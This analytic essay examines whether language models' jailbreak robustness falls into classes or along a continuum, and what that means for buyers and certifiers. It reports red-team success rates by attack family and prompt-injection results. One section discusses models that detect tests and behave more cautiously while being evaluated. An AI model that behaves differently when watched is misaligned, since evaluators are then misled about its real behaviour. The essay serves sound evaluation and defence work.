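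More recent results are mixed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the jailbreak attempts. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains, the test covers the safeguards that developers ship, so the results apply to whole systems, not models alone.

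Holding in a test of this kind presumably means that the testers found no reliable jailbreak with the effort they put in. The model may still give some harmful responses. For example, the automated search in the red-team study described earlier succeeded in some of its attempts against Fable 5. The two results don't conflict, because an attack that works only now and then is much less useful to someone who needs correct help with a long series of steps.

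A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the next attacker will use the same attacks, and a new technique could suddenly raise the rate.

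## What a taxometric study of language models would need

Searches of research archives and the web through early December 2026 found no published taxometric analysis of language models' robustness, though they may have missed one. The closest work uses factor and item response models and doesn't test for classes. A convincing study would require more than running taxometric procedures on existing scores.

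No available dataset has everything a taxometric study would need. *Jailbreak Foundry* covers 30 attacks but only ten models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, but mostly on plain harmful requests. Helm and colleagues gave jailbreak prompts to 79 models but grouped the prompts by topic, and a taxometric study would need a separate score for each family of attacks.

The 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained come closest to what a taxometric study would need. The researchers published the judge's verdicts, so someone could run taxometric procedures on them today. But the models are all small, and their safety training differed only in the order of the examples. They therefore lack the larger differences in safety training that are among the most likely causes of a distinct class.

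### Too few models

Taxometric researchers usually want at least 300 cases, so pools of 10, 81, 134 or 192 models are too small. *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, left its replication sample out of the taxometric analysis because the sample was too small.

The limit isn't absolute, since Stamovlasis and colleagues cite simulations in which especially good results on some data requirements compensated for a shortfall on another. 200 models might therefore be enough if the groups were very far apart. But a class that made up 5% of 192 models would have only about ten members, and they might all come from one or two developers.

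### Models are relatives

Developers release models in families. Of the 192 models, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and seven developers supplied 122. A family can also include models from more than one company. One of DeepSeek's entries is built on Meta's Llama and another on Qwen. Two entries may be the same model. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues questioned both again, the two models' answers differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of prompts, and each model's answers differed from its own earlier ones on slightly more.

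The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. If n models come in families of m, and r is the correlation between members of a family, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 134 models come in families of six, and scores within a family have a correlation, r, of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.5, or 3.5, so the models count as about 38 independent cases. This formula is for averages, but taxometric procedures also use covariances. For covariances of normally distributed scores, r² replaces r, which gives about 60 cases, still far fewer than 300.

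Real families differ in size, and large ones further reduce the effective number of independent cases. If each of the 36 developers counts as one family, the average model in the pool of 192 belongs to a family of about 15. With the same assumed correlation of 0.5, the 192 models estimate a simple average only about as precisely as 24 independent cases would.

Adding more models from the same developers would hardly help. If models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of Qwen models would count as no more than two independent cases. An effective sample size of 300 would therefore require at least 150 developers.

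The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest it is reasonable. Training data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often their models broke, so two models with the same data but different first training runs should correlate at about 0.49. The first training run accounted for another 32%, so two models built on the same base model should correlate at about 0.81. On these figures, which have wide margins of error, their 150 models are equivalent to about 40 independent cases.

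Similarities within a model family can also be mistaken for a category of robustness. If each attack succeeded at a similar rate against all 36 Qwen models, and those rates differed from the rates for the other models, the procedures could find a class containing 19% of the pool. The class would be real, but it would identify models made by Alibaba, so calling its members robust or brittle would be misleading.

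### A pool of whatever was available

Stewart and colleagues used the 81 models that happened to be on the leaderboard, which they call a convenience sample. The closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench prompts on average, and the open-weight ones 50.7%. Adding many weak open-weight models could produce a second group, just as adding diagnosed people did in the autism simulations.

Adding models can also hide a class. In the study by Helm and colleagues, changing the system prompt moved a single Gemma model across more than half of the scale. Counting all 100 versions as separate cases would fill much of any gap in the middle.

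Some pools contain models that hardly belong. The list of 192 includes Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to classify content as safe or unsafe, not to answer requests. A few such models won't matter much in a large sample, but they could make up most of a small class.

### Prompts that tell researchers nothing

A prompt that every model passes can't reveal any difference between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 prompts and kept 5,067 after removing those that had no usable answers or that gave the same result for every model. Many of the rest were probably not much use either. In item response theory, the information that a prompt gives about a model is

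information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. With a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.02 when P is 98%. It would take about 13 prompts of the easier kind to learn as much as from one of the harder kind.

However, a study should include prompts that separate models across the whole range of robustness, not only those that best separate models in the middle. Sharply discriminating prompts of similar difficulty can produce two peaks in the scores even when robustness is continuous, as the earlier calculations showed. Kliem and colleagues recommend covering the whole range when measuring a continuous trait, and researchers should do the same when they don't yet know whether robustness is continuous.

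### Models that notice the test

A model may be more cautious when it recognises a test than with an ordinary user. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this with system prompts that announced an evaluation and asked for maximum caution. When the instruction applied to every prompt, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units, on a scale where the standard deviation is usually about 1.

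This is more than enough to create a false class. If a third of models recognised tests and reacted as strongly, they could differ from the others on every indicator by more than the 1.25 standard deviations that taxometric procedures need. The study would then find a class of models that recognise tests, but these might be no more robust than other models in ordinary use.

The researchers also tried to detect the extra caution. One check, which looks for unlikely patterns such as a model failing easy prompts but passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of runs in which the models were cautious only on some prompts. It caught only 35% of runs in which they were cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like a more robust one. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout, but this works only if the model behaved normally the first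 time. The models were following an instruction, and one that had learned to behave differently in tests might be harder to catch.

### A feasible design

Researchers would first have to define the population. One workable definition is every general-purpose chat model that customers can use through a large public catalogue on a given date, with default settings and the provider's usual filters. Kliem and colleagues drew school classes at random from a complete list of ninth-grade classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. A catalogue is a similar list, but short enough that researchers could test every suitable model. They would leave out base models and classifiers, and count each set of weights only once.

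Researchers would also have to work quickly, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model's results had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions over two months. Simply repeating the test would have changed about 2%.

The next step is to build the indicators. *Screening for Perinatal Anxiety Using the Childbirth Fear Questionnaire*, which includes a taxometric analysis of fear of childbirth, cites a recommendation to use three to five that don't duplicate each other. A study of language models could use one indicator for each of four families of attack, such as role-play, encoding, translation and persuasion. Each indicator would be the log-odds that a single attempt succeeds, estimated from ten attempts at each of 100 requests. Each family would use different requests, so that a model's reaction to any one request affects only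 one indicator.

With 300 models, this comes to 1.2 million responses, which is affordable. Helm and colleagues made about 1.5 million model calls in one experiment for roughly $1,000. The most capable models cost more, and judging the answers adds to the cost, but the shortage of unrelated models is a bigger obstacle than money.

People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each developer's models. When Chang and colleagues corrected for their judge's errors, the average rate at which the models they tested broke fell from 52.8% to 27.8%. Researchers running the study could also word some prompts like ordinary messages and see whether any models do worse on them than on prompts that are obviously from a test.

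Before running the procedures, the researchers would sort the models into two provisional groups and check that the groups differ enough on each indicator. They should sort by something other than the scores, such as whether the developer says it trained the model against jailbreaks, because groups split by score can pass this check even when there are no classes. For example, suppose robustness is a continuum with bell-shaped scores, and each indicator correlates at 0.8 with the total. Splitting the models at the median total would give two groups that differ by about 1.66 standard deviations on every indicator, which is easily enough to pass.

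The researchers could then run MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode, as in the gaming study, and average the three CCFIs, but the usual comparison data would be unsuitable. Wang and Ruscio don't mention relationships between cases in their examples of the features that the simulations copy from the real data. A simulated continuum made of unrelated cases would probably give a smoother curve than a real continuum made of model families, so the real curve could look too much like one produced by a class.

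A better simulation would copy the families too. If the real pool has 36 Qwen models, some of which share a base model, so would every simulated pool. For the continuum, each model's robustness would be the sum of three amounts:

robustness = developer's part + base model's part + model's own part

In the simulation with classes, related models would be more likely to share a class. The researchers would adjust both simulations until related models resembled each other as much as they do in the real data. This needs new software, which they should test on simulated pools before collecting any real scores. If the software often finds a class in a simulated continuum, or can't tell the two structures apart, the pool has too few models or the models are too closely related to answer the question. This could easily happen with only 36 developers.

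Researchers should then repeat the whole analysis, leaving out each developer in turn. If the class disappears without Qwen, it was probably just the Qwen model family. Open-weight and closed models are also worth analysing separately if there are enough of each. Kliem and colleagues analysed boys and girls separately and got CCFIs of 0.16 and 0.39 with the American criteria, both of which support a continuum.

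Finally, the researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before they see the results. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* added its taxometric analysis after examining its clusters, and properly described the analysis as exploratory. The table gives one possible set of rules, using the wider ambiguous zone that James and colleagues adopted.

| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
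|---|---|
| Two classes | The average CCFI is above 0.60 whichever developer is left out and with either of two judges. Estimates of the class's size agree to within about 10 percentage points, and mostly the same models belong to it when the indicators change. |
| Continuum | The average CCFI is below 0.40 in all the same analyses. |
| No verdict | The results are mixed or in between, or the real curves look unlike both kinds of simulated curve. |

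The exact thresholds are debatable, and the software tests might show that they need to be stricter. But "no verdict" has to be one of the options, because taxometric studies fairly often end without one, as *Persistently ambiguous* did.

### Building a population

If the catalogue contains too few unrelated models, researchers could make their own. They could start from the 75 base models in Chang and colleagues' study and give copies of each different amounts of safety training, from none to a great deal. This would show whether resistance changes gradually or suddenly in many models, rather than in just one, as in the earlier suggestion of stopping a model's fine-tuning at various points.

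Repeating this with larger models would take a lot of computing if the base models had to be new. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, at about 15,000 processor-hours each. At that rate, 300 models would take about 4.5 million processor-hours. Because the researchers would have decided how many models received each amount of training, the results would also show only what this kind of training does, not how robustness is distributed among the models people can buy.

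### Whether a manufactured population has a structure to find

Language models are products, so one could object that there is nothing to discover about how they are grouped. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power (2025)* describes the population of machines as "much more arbitrary and changing" than the human one, so it bases its classification of abilities on general theories of cognition rather than on how existing machines differ. A company could fill the gap between two classes of model by releasing 50 models with intermediate robustness, whereas nobody can fill the gaps between blood groups in this way.

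I think this objection limits what a study could show but doesn't make the question meaningless, because manufactured things can fall into real groups. Before hybrids went on sale, a buyer could choose a petrol car or an electric one, with nothing in between. That gap existed whether or not anyone classified the cars, even though manufacturers could close it and later did. Likewise, there is a fact about whether the language models on offer on a particular date fall into two groups.

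The answer would still depend on how researchers weight the models. In a catalogue, a hobbyist's model counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users. If researchers weighted models by their number of users, a handful would dominate, and the spread of robustness could look quite different. Either method is valid, but researchers have to state which one they used.

The answer would also go out of date. Helm and colleagues note that providers have already withdrawn some of the model versions they tested. Researchers could repeat the study every year. If the gap remained after many new developers had tried different methods, that would suggest there is a technical reason for it. Trying to build a model in the gap would be a more direct test. If that were easy, the gap would probably be due to what companies had chosen to sell.

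## What each answer implies for choosing a model

Buyers have to choose models before anyone has run such a study. How they should choose depends on whether robustness divides models into two classes or varies along one scale or several, because the same test score predicts different things in each case.

### Two classes

If models fall into two classes, a buyer should screen out the brittle ones and choose among the rest on price and ability. The screening can be short. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against every robust model and 40% against every brittle one. A buyer who tries 20 attack prompts on each model and rejects any that fails more than three will classify about 98% of models correctly.

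If all models in the robust class are equally robust, paying extra for a slightly better score among the models that passed would be a waste. Membership in a real class should also predict how well a model resists attacks the buyer didn't try. If models in the class do vary, the buyer has to weigh their differences as they would if robustness were a continuum.

Some buyers could reasonably consider a brittle model. For example, a firm that uses a model only to summarise its own reports for a few trusted employees has little to fear from jailbreaks.

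### One scale

If robustness is a continuum, a buyer has to weigh it against price and usefulness. Tests also have to be longer, because a buyer needs about 430 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 5% and 10%.

One way to compare models is by their expected cost over a year:

price + (attacks × success rate × damage per success) + (harmless requests × refusal rate × cost per refusal)

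The last term covers over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks and a million harmless requests a year. A strict model fails against 2% of the attacks and refuses 5% of the harmless requests, while a lenient model at the same price fails against 6% and refuses 1%. The strict model prevents 40 successful attacks but refuses 40,000 more harmless requests. If each refusal costs 50 cents in extra staff work, the strict model is better only if a successful attack does more than $500 of damage.

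A buyer should look for a model that does well on both counts before making such a trade. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open-weight models, though it tested harmful prompts, not jailbreaks. A higher price doesn't guarantee more robustness. Anthropic's Opus 5 costs half as much as its Fable 5, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Yet in a test of indirect prompt injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

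A model's size is a poor substitute for a robustness test. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found attack success rates of 30.8% against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% against one with 8 billion, and 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. More training doesn't always help either. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested one model after each of three successive stages of further training. Within ten attempts, jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third.

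A buyer can also add protection to a cheaper model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) recommends choosing a defence based on the buyer's tightest constraint. For ordinary consumer products, it suggests a separate filter that checks the model's answers. It recommends the most conservative defences only for high-stakes uses, because they can make a model much less helpful.

### When the ranking depends on the attacker

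A single success rate may not be enough to rank two models, even against one kind of attack. Suppose Model A gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests on one attempt and to 60% within 100 attempts, while Model B does so for 4% and 20%. If all requests were equally hard, the figures for 100 attempts would be 87% for A and 98% for B, so some requests must be harder than others. B's failures are more concentrated in a few easy requests than A's are.

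The statistical model that Feng and colleagues use for such differences gives the success rates in between:

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 12% |
| 100 | 60% | 20% |

The curves cross at about five attempts. Suppose 50 attackers a year each try to get the model to comply with one harmful request, and stop when they succeed. Suppose also that B costs $20,000 a year more than A. The table adds this $20,000 to B's expected losses.

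| Attempts per attacker | Damage per success | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $200 | $20,400 | A |
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 | A |
| 100 | $200 | $6,000 | $22,000 | A |
| 100 | $50,000 | $1,500,000 | $520,000 | B |

Model A is better against attackers who try only once, however much damage a successful attack does. If attackers try 100 times, model B prevents 20 successful attacks a year, so it is worth its higher price if each one would do more than $1,000 of damage.

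Most services face both kinds of attacker. B has fewer failures overall when more than about 5% of attackers make 100 attempts and the rest make one, so a small share of persistent attackers can change which model is safer. An operator who could cut everyone off after two or three attempts should prefer A, but attackers can open new accounts, or practise on a downloaded copy if the model's weights are public.

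Ehghaghi and colleagues found crossing curves when they compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Their attack used a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt. The original version was more robust when the attacker used little computing power, but the safety-trained version was more robust when the attacker used more. Within ten attempts, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version.

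Expected cost is a poor guide if a single successful attack could be ruinous. The programmer Willison (2026) advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attempts to break it. By the calculation used earlier for 1,000 failed attempts, 6,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to one in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker might do better. A buyer facing ruinous damage should limit what the model can do, whichever model it is.

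### Several scales

If resistance to different attacks forms several scales, the buyer should choose a model that resists the attacks it is likely to face. To calculate the expected cost, the buyer can estimate the damage from each kind of attack separately and add the results. This method also works if there is only one scale, or two classes, so a buyer can use it without knowing which structure is correct.

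Which of the two Qwen models is better can depend on the mix of attacks. The extra safety training helped against the rewriting attack but weakened the model against an attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of text. That attack succeeded on 36% of requests against the original and 67% against the safety-trained version. If a buyer expects only these two attacks, and both do the same damage, the safety-trained version is the better choice when more than about 57% of attacks are of the rewriting kind. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training covered prompts in natural language, which the search often doesn't produce.

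Developers' own figures are often hard to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against injections sent directly through the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. A buyer would want the same breakdown for competing models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares what four developers published about prompt injection. Anthropic covered four settings, including coding and web browsing. OpenAI and Meta each covered one, and Google covered none. Only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts, so a buyer worried about persistent attackers would have to test the other developers' models independently.

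### A test of three Claude models

The red-team study of Anthropic's models described earlier gives a detailed example of such profiles. Nicola Franco led it at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which published it on 15 June 2026, according to the institute's announcement, *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (AI4I, 2026). The first version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, covered two models and used the majority vote of three judges. The revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, so the ranking of all three models dates from after June.

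In the revised version, five language models from different companies judged the responses, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them rated the response harmful. All three tested models faced two families of attack, a search that branches out from promising prompts and a single persuasive message. Both were used on 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model.

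| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Of the three models, the newest did worst against the two families of attack that were tested on all of them. Franco writes that the strongest attack differed by model, but in the study's counts the search was the strongest against all three. The figures for repeated rewriting are less reliable because that test covered only some of the requests.

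Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to 56% of the prompts in the two shared families, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion's success rates still differed clearly, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% respectively. An empty reply to a harmful request does a buyer no harm, but a model that often returns nothing may also do so for harmless requests, which the study didn't test. This could matter in practice, since ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that changes to Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards reduced false alarms by 60%.

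The models were also weak on different subjects. In the combined results, attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, but 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Requests for help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. A newer language model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's extra failures may reflect a better attacker. Fable 5 ranked first however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product would have.

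Anthropic's own tests partly support the result. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did better than any earlier Claude model on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that with safeguards on, an automated attacker allowed 400 calls succeeded on cybersecurity tasks 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. On this evidence, Fable 5 would suit a public chatbot whose users might try to persuade it to comply with harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 would suit an assistant that reads outsiders' emails.

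A buyer may also get more than one model. On most interfaces, requests flagged by Fable 5.1's filters go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding test, every successful injection attack was against a fallback model of this kind, so the fallback model's profile also matters to the buyer.

### Labels without classes

Most buyers have no time to study success curves and need a simple label such as "robust", whether robustness is a category or a continuum. Such a label can be useful without naming a real class. For example, manufacturers sell safes by the number of minutes they withstood a stated set of tools. A shopkeeper can choose sensibly between a 15-minute safe and a 30-minute one, even though neither rating marks a natural kind.

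The safe's label is useful because it gives the cut-off and the test conditions. The label "robust" gives neither, and when two models' curves cross, it could apply to either model. Only Model A would qualify under a cut-off of 3% on a single attempt, and only Model B under a cut-off of 25% within 100 attempts. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking, as Nguyen and colleagues found. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the attempt budgets before the test and reporting results for a series of them, because otherwise a tester could pick whichever budget gives the best-looking result.

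A more useful label might read "below 5% within 100 attempts per request, against four named families of attack, with the standard filter on". It should also include the judge, the model version and the date of the test. This would still fit in a catalogue, and a buyer who expects a different kind of attack could see that the label doesn't cover it.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. When the company reports no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a buyer can look up the criteria and see that less severe jailbreaks may exist.

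Even a well-specified label doesn't show how close a model came to the cut-off. With a 5% cut-off, models with attack success rates of 4.9% and 5.1% would get different labels despite being almost equally robust, so the label should include the measured rate. A buyer could expect good results against untested attacks if the label named a real class, but not if it were based only on a cut-off, however carefully chosen.

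## What each answer implies for certification thresholds

A certifier whose threshold falls between two almost equally robust models has to pass one and fail the other. If models fall into two classes, the certifier can defend the threshold by showing that it matches the boundary between them, but on a continuum there is no boundary until the certifier sets one.

### Finding a boundary and setting one

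Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against every robust model and 40% of the time against every brittle one. A certifier sends each model 100 independent attack prompts and counts the harmful responses, k. If the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is the value of k that is equally likely to come from either class:

k × log(0.40 / 0.02) = (100 − k) × log(0.98 / 0.60)

The solution is about 14, so a model with 14 or fewer harmful responses should pass. Two certifiers who measured the classes well would get the same answer even if they disagreed about how much harm is acceptable. A certifier who thought passing a brittle model was 100 times as bad as failing a robust one would only lower the cut-off to about 13.

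If robustness is a continuum, further tests of models can't determine the right threshold, so the certifier has to set it by how much harm it will accept. If it expects 10,000 attempts a year and can accept 500 minor harmful answers, it can allow up to 5% of attempts to succeed. If the answers could help someone build a weapon and it will accept only one a year, the limit is 0.01%.

Medical examiners also set pass marks without assuming that graduates fall into two natural groups, one on each side of the mark. In the Angoff method, a common way of setting such marks, experts estimate the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. If their estimates for a 100-question paper average 62%, the pass mark is 62. The experts have chosen this mark, but they can explain their choice, and a second panel can check whether it would choose a similar one.

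A certifier could likewise ask experts how often a barely acceptable product might fail on each kind of request, because a single limit for all kinds can give odd results. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that the average rate of unsafe responses under attack ranged from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property. With a 15% limit, the models would on average pass in only one of the 11 categories, child sexual exploitation, where hardly anyone would accept a failure rate near 15%.

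### Mistakes near the limit

The table shows how often a test of 100 independent prompts gives the wrong verdict when the limit is 15%. A model passes if it gives 15 or fewer harmful responses.

| True failure rate | Correct verdict | Chance of the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pass | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 10% | Pass | 4% |
| 12% | Pass | 14% |
| 14% | Pass | 32% |
| 16% | Fail | 46% |
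| 18% | Fail | 26% |
| 20% | Fail | 13% |
| 40% | Fail | About 1 in 20 million |

If every model has a true failure rate of either 2% or 40%, the certifier will almost never make a mistake. If robustness is a continuum, many models may have true rates between 10% and 20%, and the test will often misjudge them. It will wrongly fail a model with a true rate of 14% about a third of the time.

A longer test narrows the range in which mistakes are common but doesn't remove it. The certifier needs about 3,300 prompts to have only a 5% chance of failing the 14% model, and a model with a true rate of 14.5% would still fail that test about a fifth of the time. A model at 14% and one at 16% are almost equally robust, so these mistakes do limited harm in themselves. They matter because the certificate treats the two models so differently.

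Retakes make wrong passes more likely. A model with a true rate of 18% passes the 100-prompt test 26% of the time, so a developer who can take it three times with new prompts has a 60% chance of passing at least once. A certifier should therefore limit retakes or combine the results of all attempts.

If robustness forms several scales, a certifier may reasonably set a separate limit for each kind of attack, so that a good result against role-play can't make up for a bad one against encoding. But a model with a true attack success rate of 12% on each of four scales, which is within the limits, would fail at least one of four 100-prompt tests about 46% of the time. Each test would have to be longer to keep wrong failures as rare as they are with a single test.

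### The MLCommons grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses five grades instead of a single pass mark. Maple and colleagues apply these grades to jailbreaks. They divide a system's rate of violating responses by a reference system's rate, and the ratio determines every grade except the highest.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
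| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference is the second-best "accessible" system (an open-weight model below a certain size) when nobody is attacking it. At least two accessible systems will therefore always earn Good or better on plain requests, however unsafe all of them are. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which explains the same scale for ordinary safety tests, Good means a competitive level of safety given the state of the art. It doesn't mean that the remaining harm is acceptable.

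A system's grade can change even when only the reference has changed. The last column shows the grade of a system that violates the standard a constant 12% of the time.

| Reference rate | Very Good | Good | Fair | Grade of the 12% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Up to 12.5% | Up to 37.5% | Up to 75% | Very Good |
| 10% | Up to 5% | Up to 15% | Up to 30% | Good |
| 4% | Up to 2% | Up to 6% | Up to 12% | Poor |

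This is partly the purpose of a relative scale, since the standard rises as ordinary systems improve. But the reference can also change because the definition of an accessible model changes. The ordinary safety benchmark limited accessible models to fewer than 15 billion parameters, while the jailbreak benchmark allows up to 31 billion. Adding systems to the pool can't make the second-best result on a given test worse, and it may make it better, so the wider definition alone could lower other systems' grades.

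The reference rate also has a margin of error. If a reference system gives unsafe answers to 10% of the benchmark's 264 plain requests, its true rate could reasonably be from about 6.4% to 13.6%. The upper limit for Good, nominally 15%, could then be from 9.6% to 20.4%.

Changing the reference would disrupt grading less if models fell into two classes. With a brittle reference at 40%, robust models at 2% earn Very Good and brittle ones earn Good. With a robust reference at 2%, robust models earn Good and brittle ones earn Poor, so the two classes still get different grades. On a continuum, a new reference moves the cut-offs through the middle of the population, so similar models that used to share a grade may get different ones.

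### What it takes to show a rate of 0.1%

The top grade is the only one with an absolute limit. MLCommons calls fewer than 0.1% violating responses its current ideal goal. Showing that a system meets this goal takes a long test, even if the system never fails. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is 0.999^n, and this falls to 5% when

n = log(0.05) / log(0.999) ≈ 2,995

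A certifier who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4,700. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

MLCommons grades the measured rate and doesn't require this level of proof. One violation in 264 plain requests is a rate of 0.38%, above the 0.1% limit for Excellent, so a system needs a perfect score to earn that grade. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would get a perfect score about 27% of the time. A perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1.1%.

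Testers can collect more responses under attack. Sending all 264 of the benchmark's requests through all 11 attacks gives 2,904 responses, which is close to 3,000. But these aren't independent, because each request appears 11 times. If results for the same request correlate at 0.3, the responses provide about as much information as 726 independent ones, and testers who saw no failures could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%.

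The judge's mistakes are a bigger obstacle. For a perfectly safe system to score 0.1%, the judge can wrongly flag only one safe response in 1,000. On the human-labelled responses described earlier, it wrongly flagged 379 in 1,000. Its error rate on the benchmark as a whole must be lower, but even a rate 100 times lower would be almost four times the limit.

The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but one person labelled the other 819. Maple and colleagues say that the benchmark's absolute rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates". They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades because comparison with a reference cancels part of the error that all systems share.

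If the judge misses the same share of violations for two systems, the ratio of their measured violation rates stays the same, but false alarms move it toward 1. Suppose the reference has a true rate of 5% and another system has a true rate of 20%, which should be graded Poor because the ratio is 4. If the judge misses 16.4% of violations, as it did on the labelled responses, and makes no other mistakes, the measured rates are 4.2% and 16.7%, and the ratio is still 4. If it also flags 5% of safe responses, the rates become 8.9% and 20.7%, the ratio falls to 2.3, and the system is graded Fair. False alarms therefore make bad systems look better relative to the reference.

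For a very robust system, people can solve much of this problem by reading every response the judge flags. If the judge flagged 5% of safe responses, they would have about 150 to read in a test of 3,000. They would still not see the violations the judge missed. If the judge misses 16.4% of violations, the certifier needs about 3,600 trials without a confirmed violation to make up for this.

### What current rules and schemes ask for

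The European rules and schemes in use in December 2026 rely on judgement, while China's national standard uses numbers. The AI Act's rule on robustness, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, with measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate. The article requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not robustness levels. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage. The legal study *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the Act's terms with machine learning research, partly to inform the development of those benchmarks and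 methods.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the current timetable and mentions delays in preparing technical standards as one difficulty. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk.

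The same regulation added a rule that has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them, so the rule in effect requires adversarial robustness. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so regulators and courts will have to decide what is sufficient in each case.

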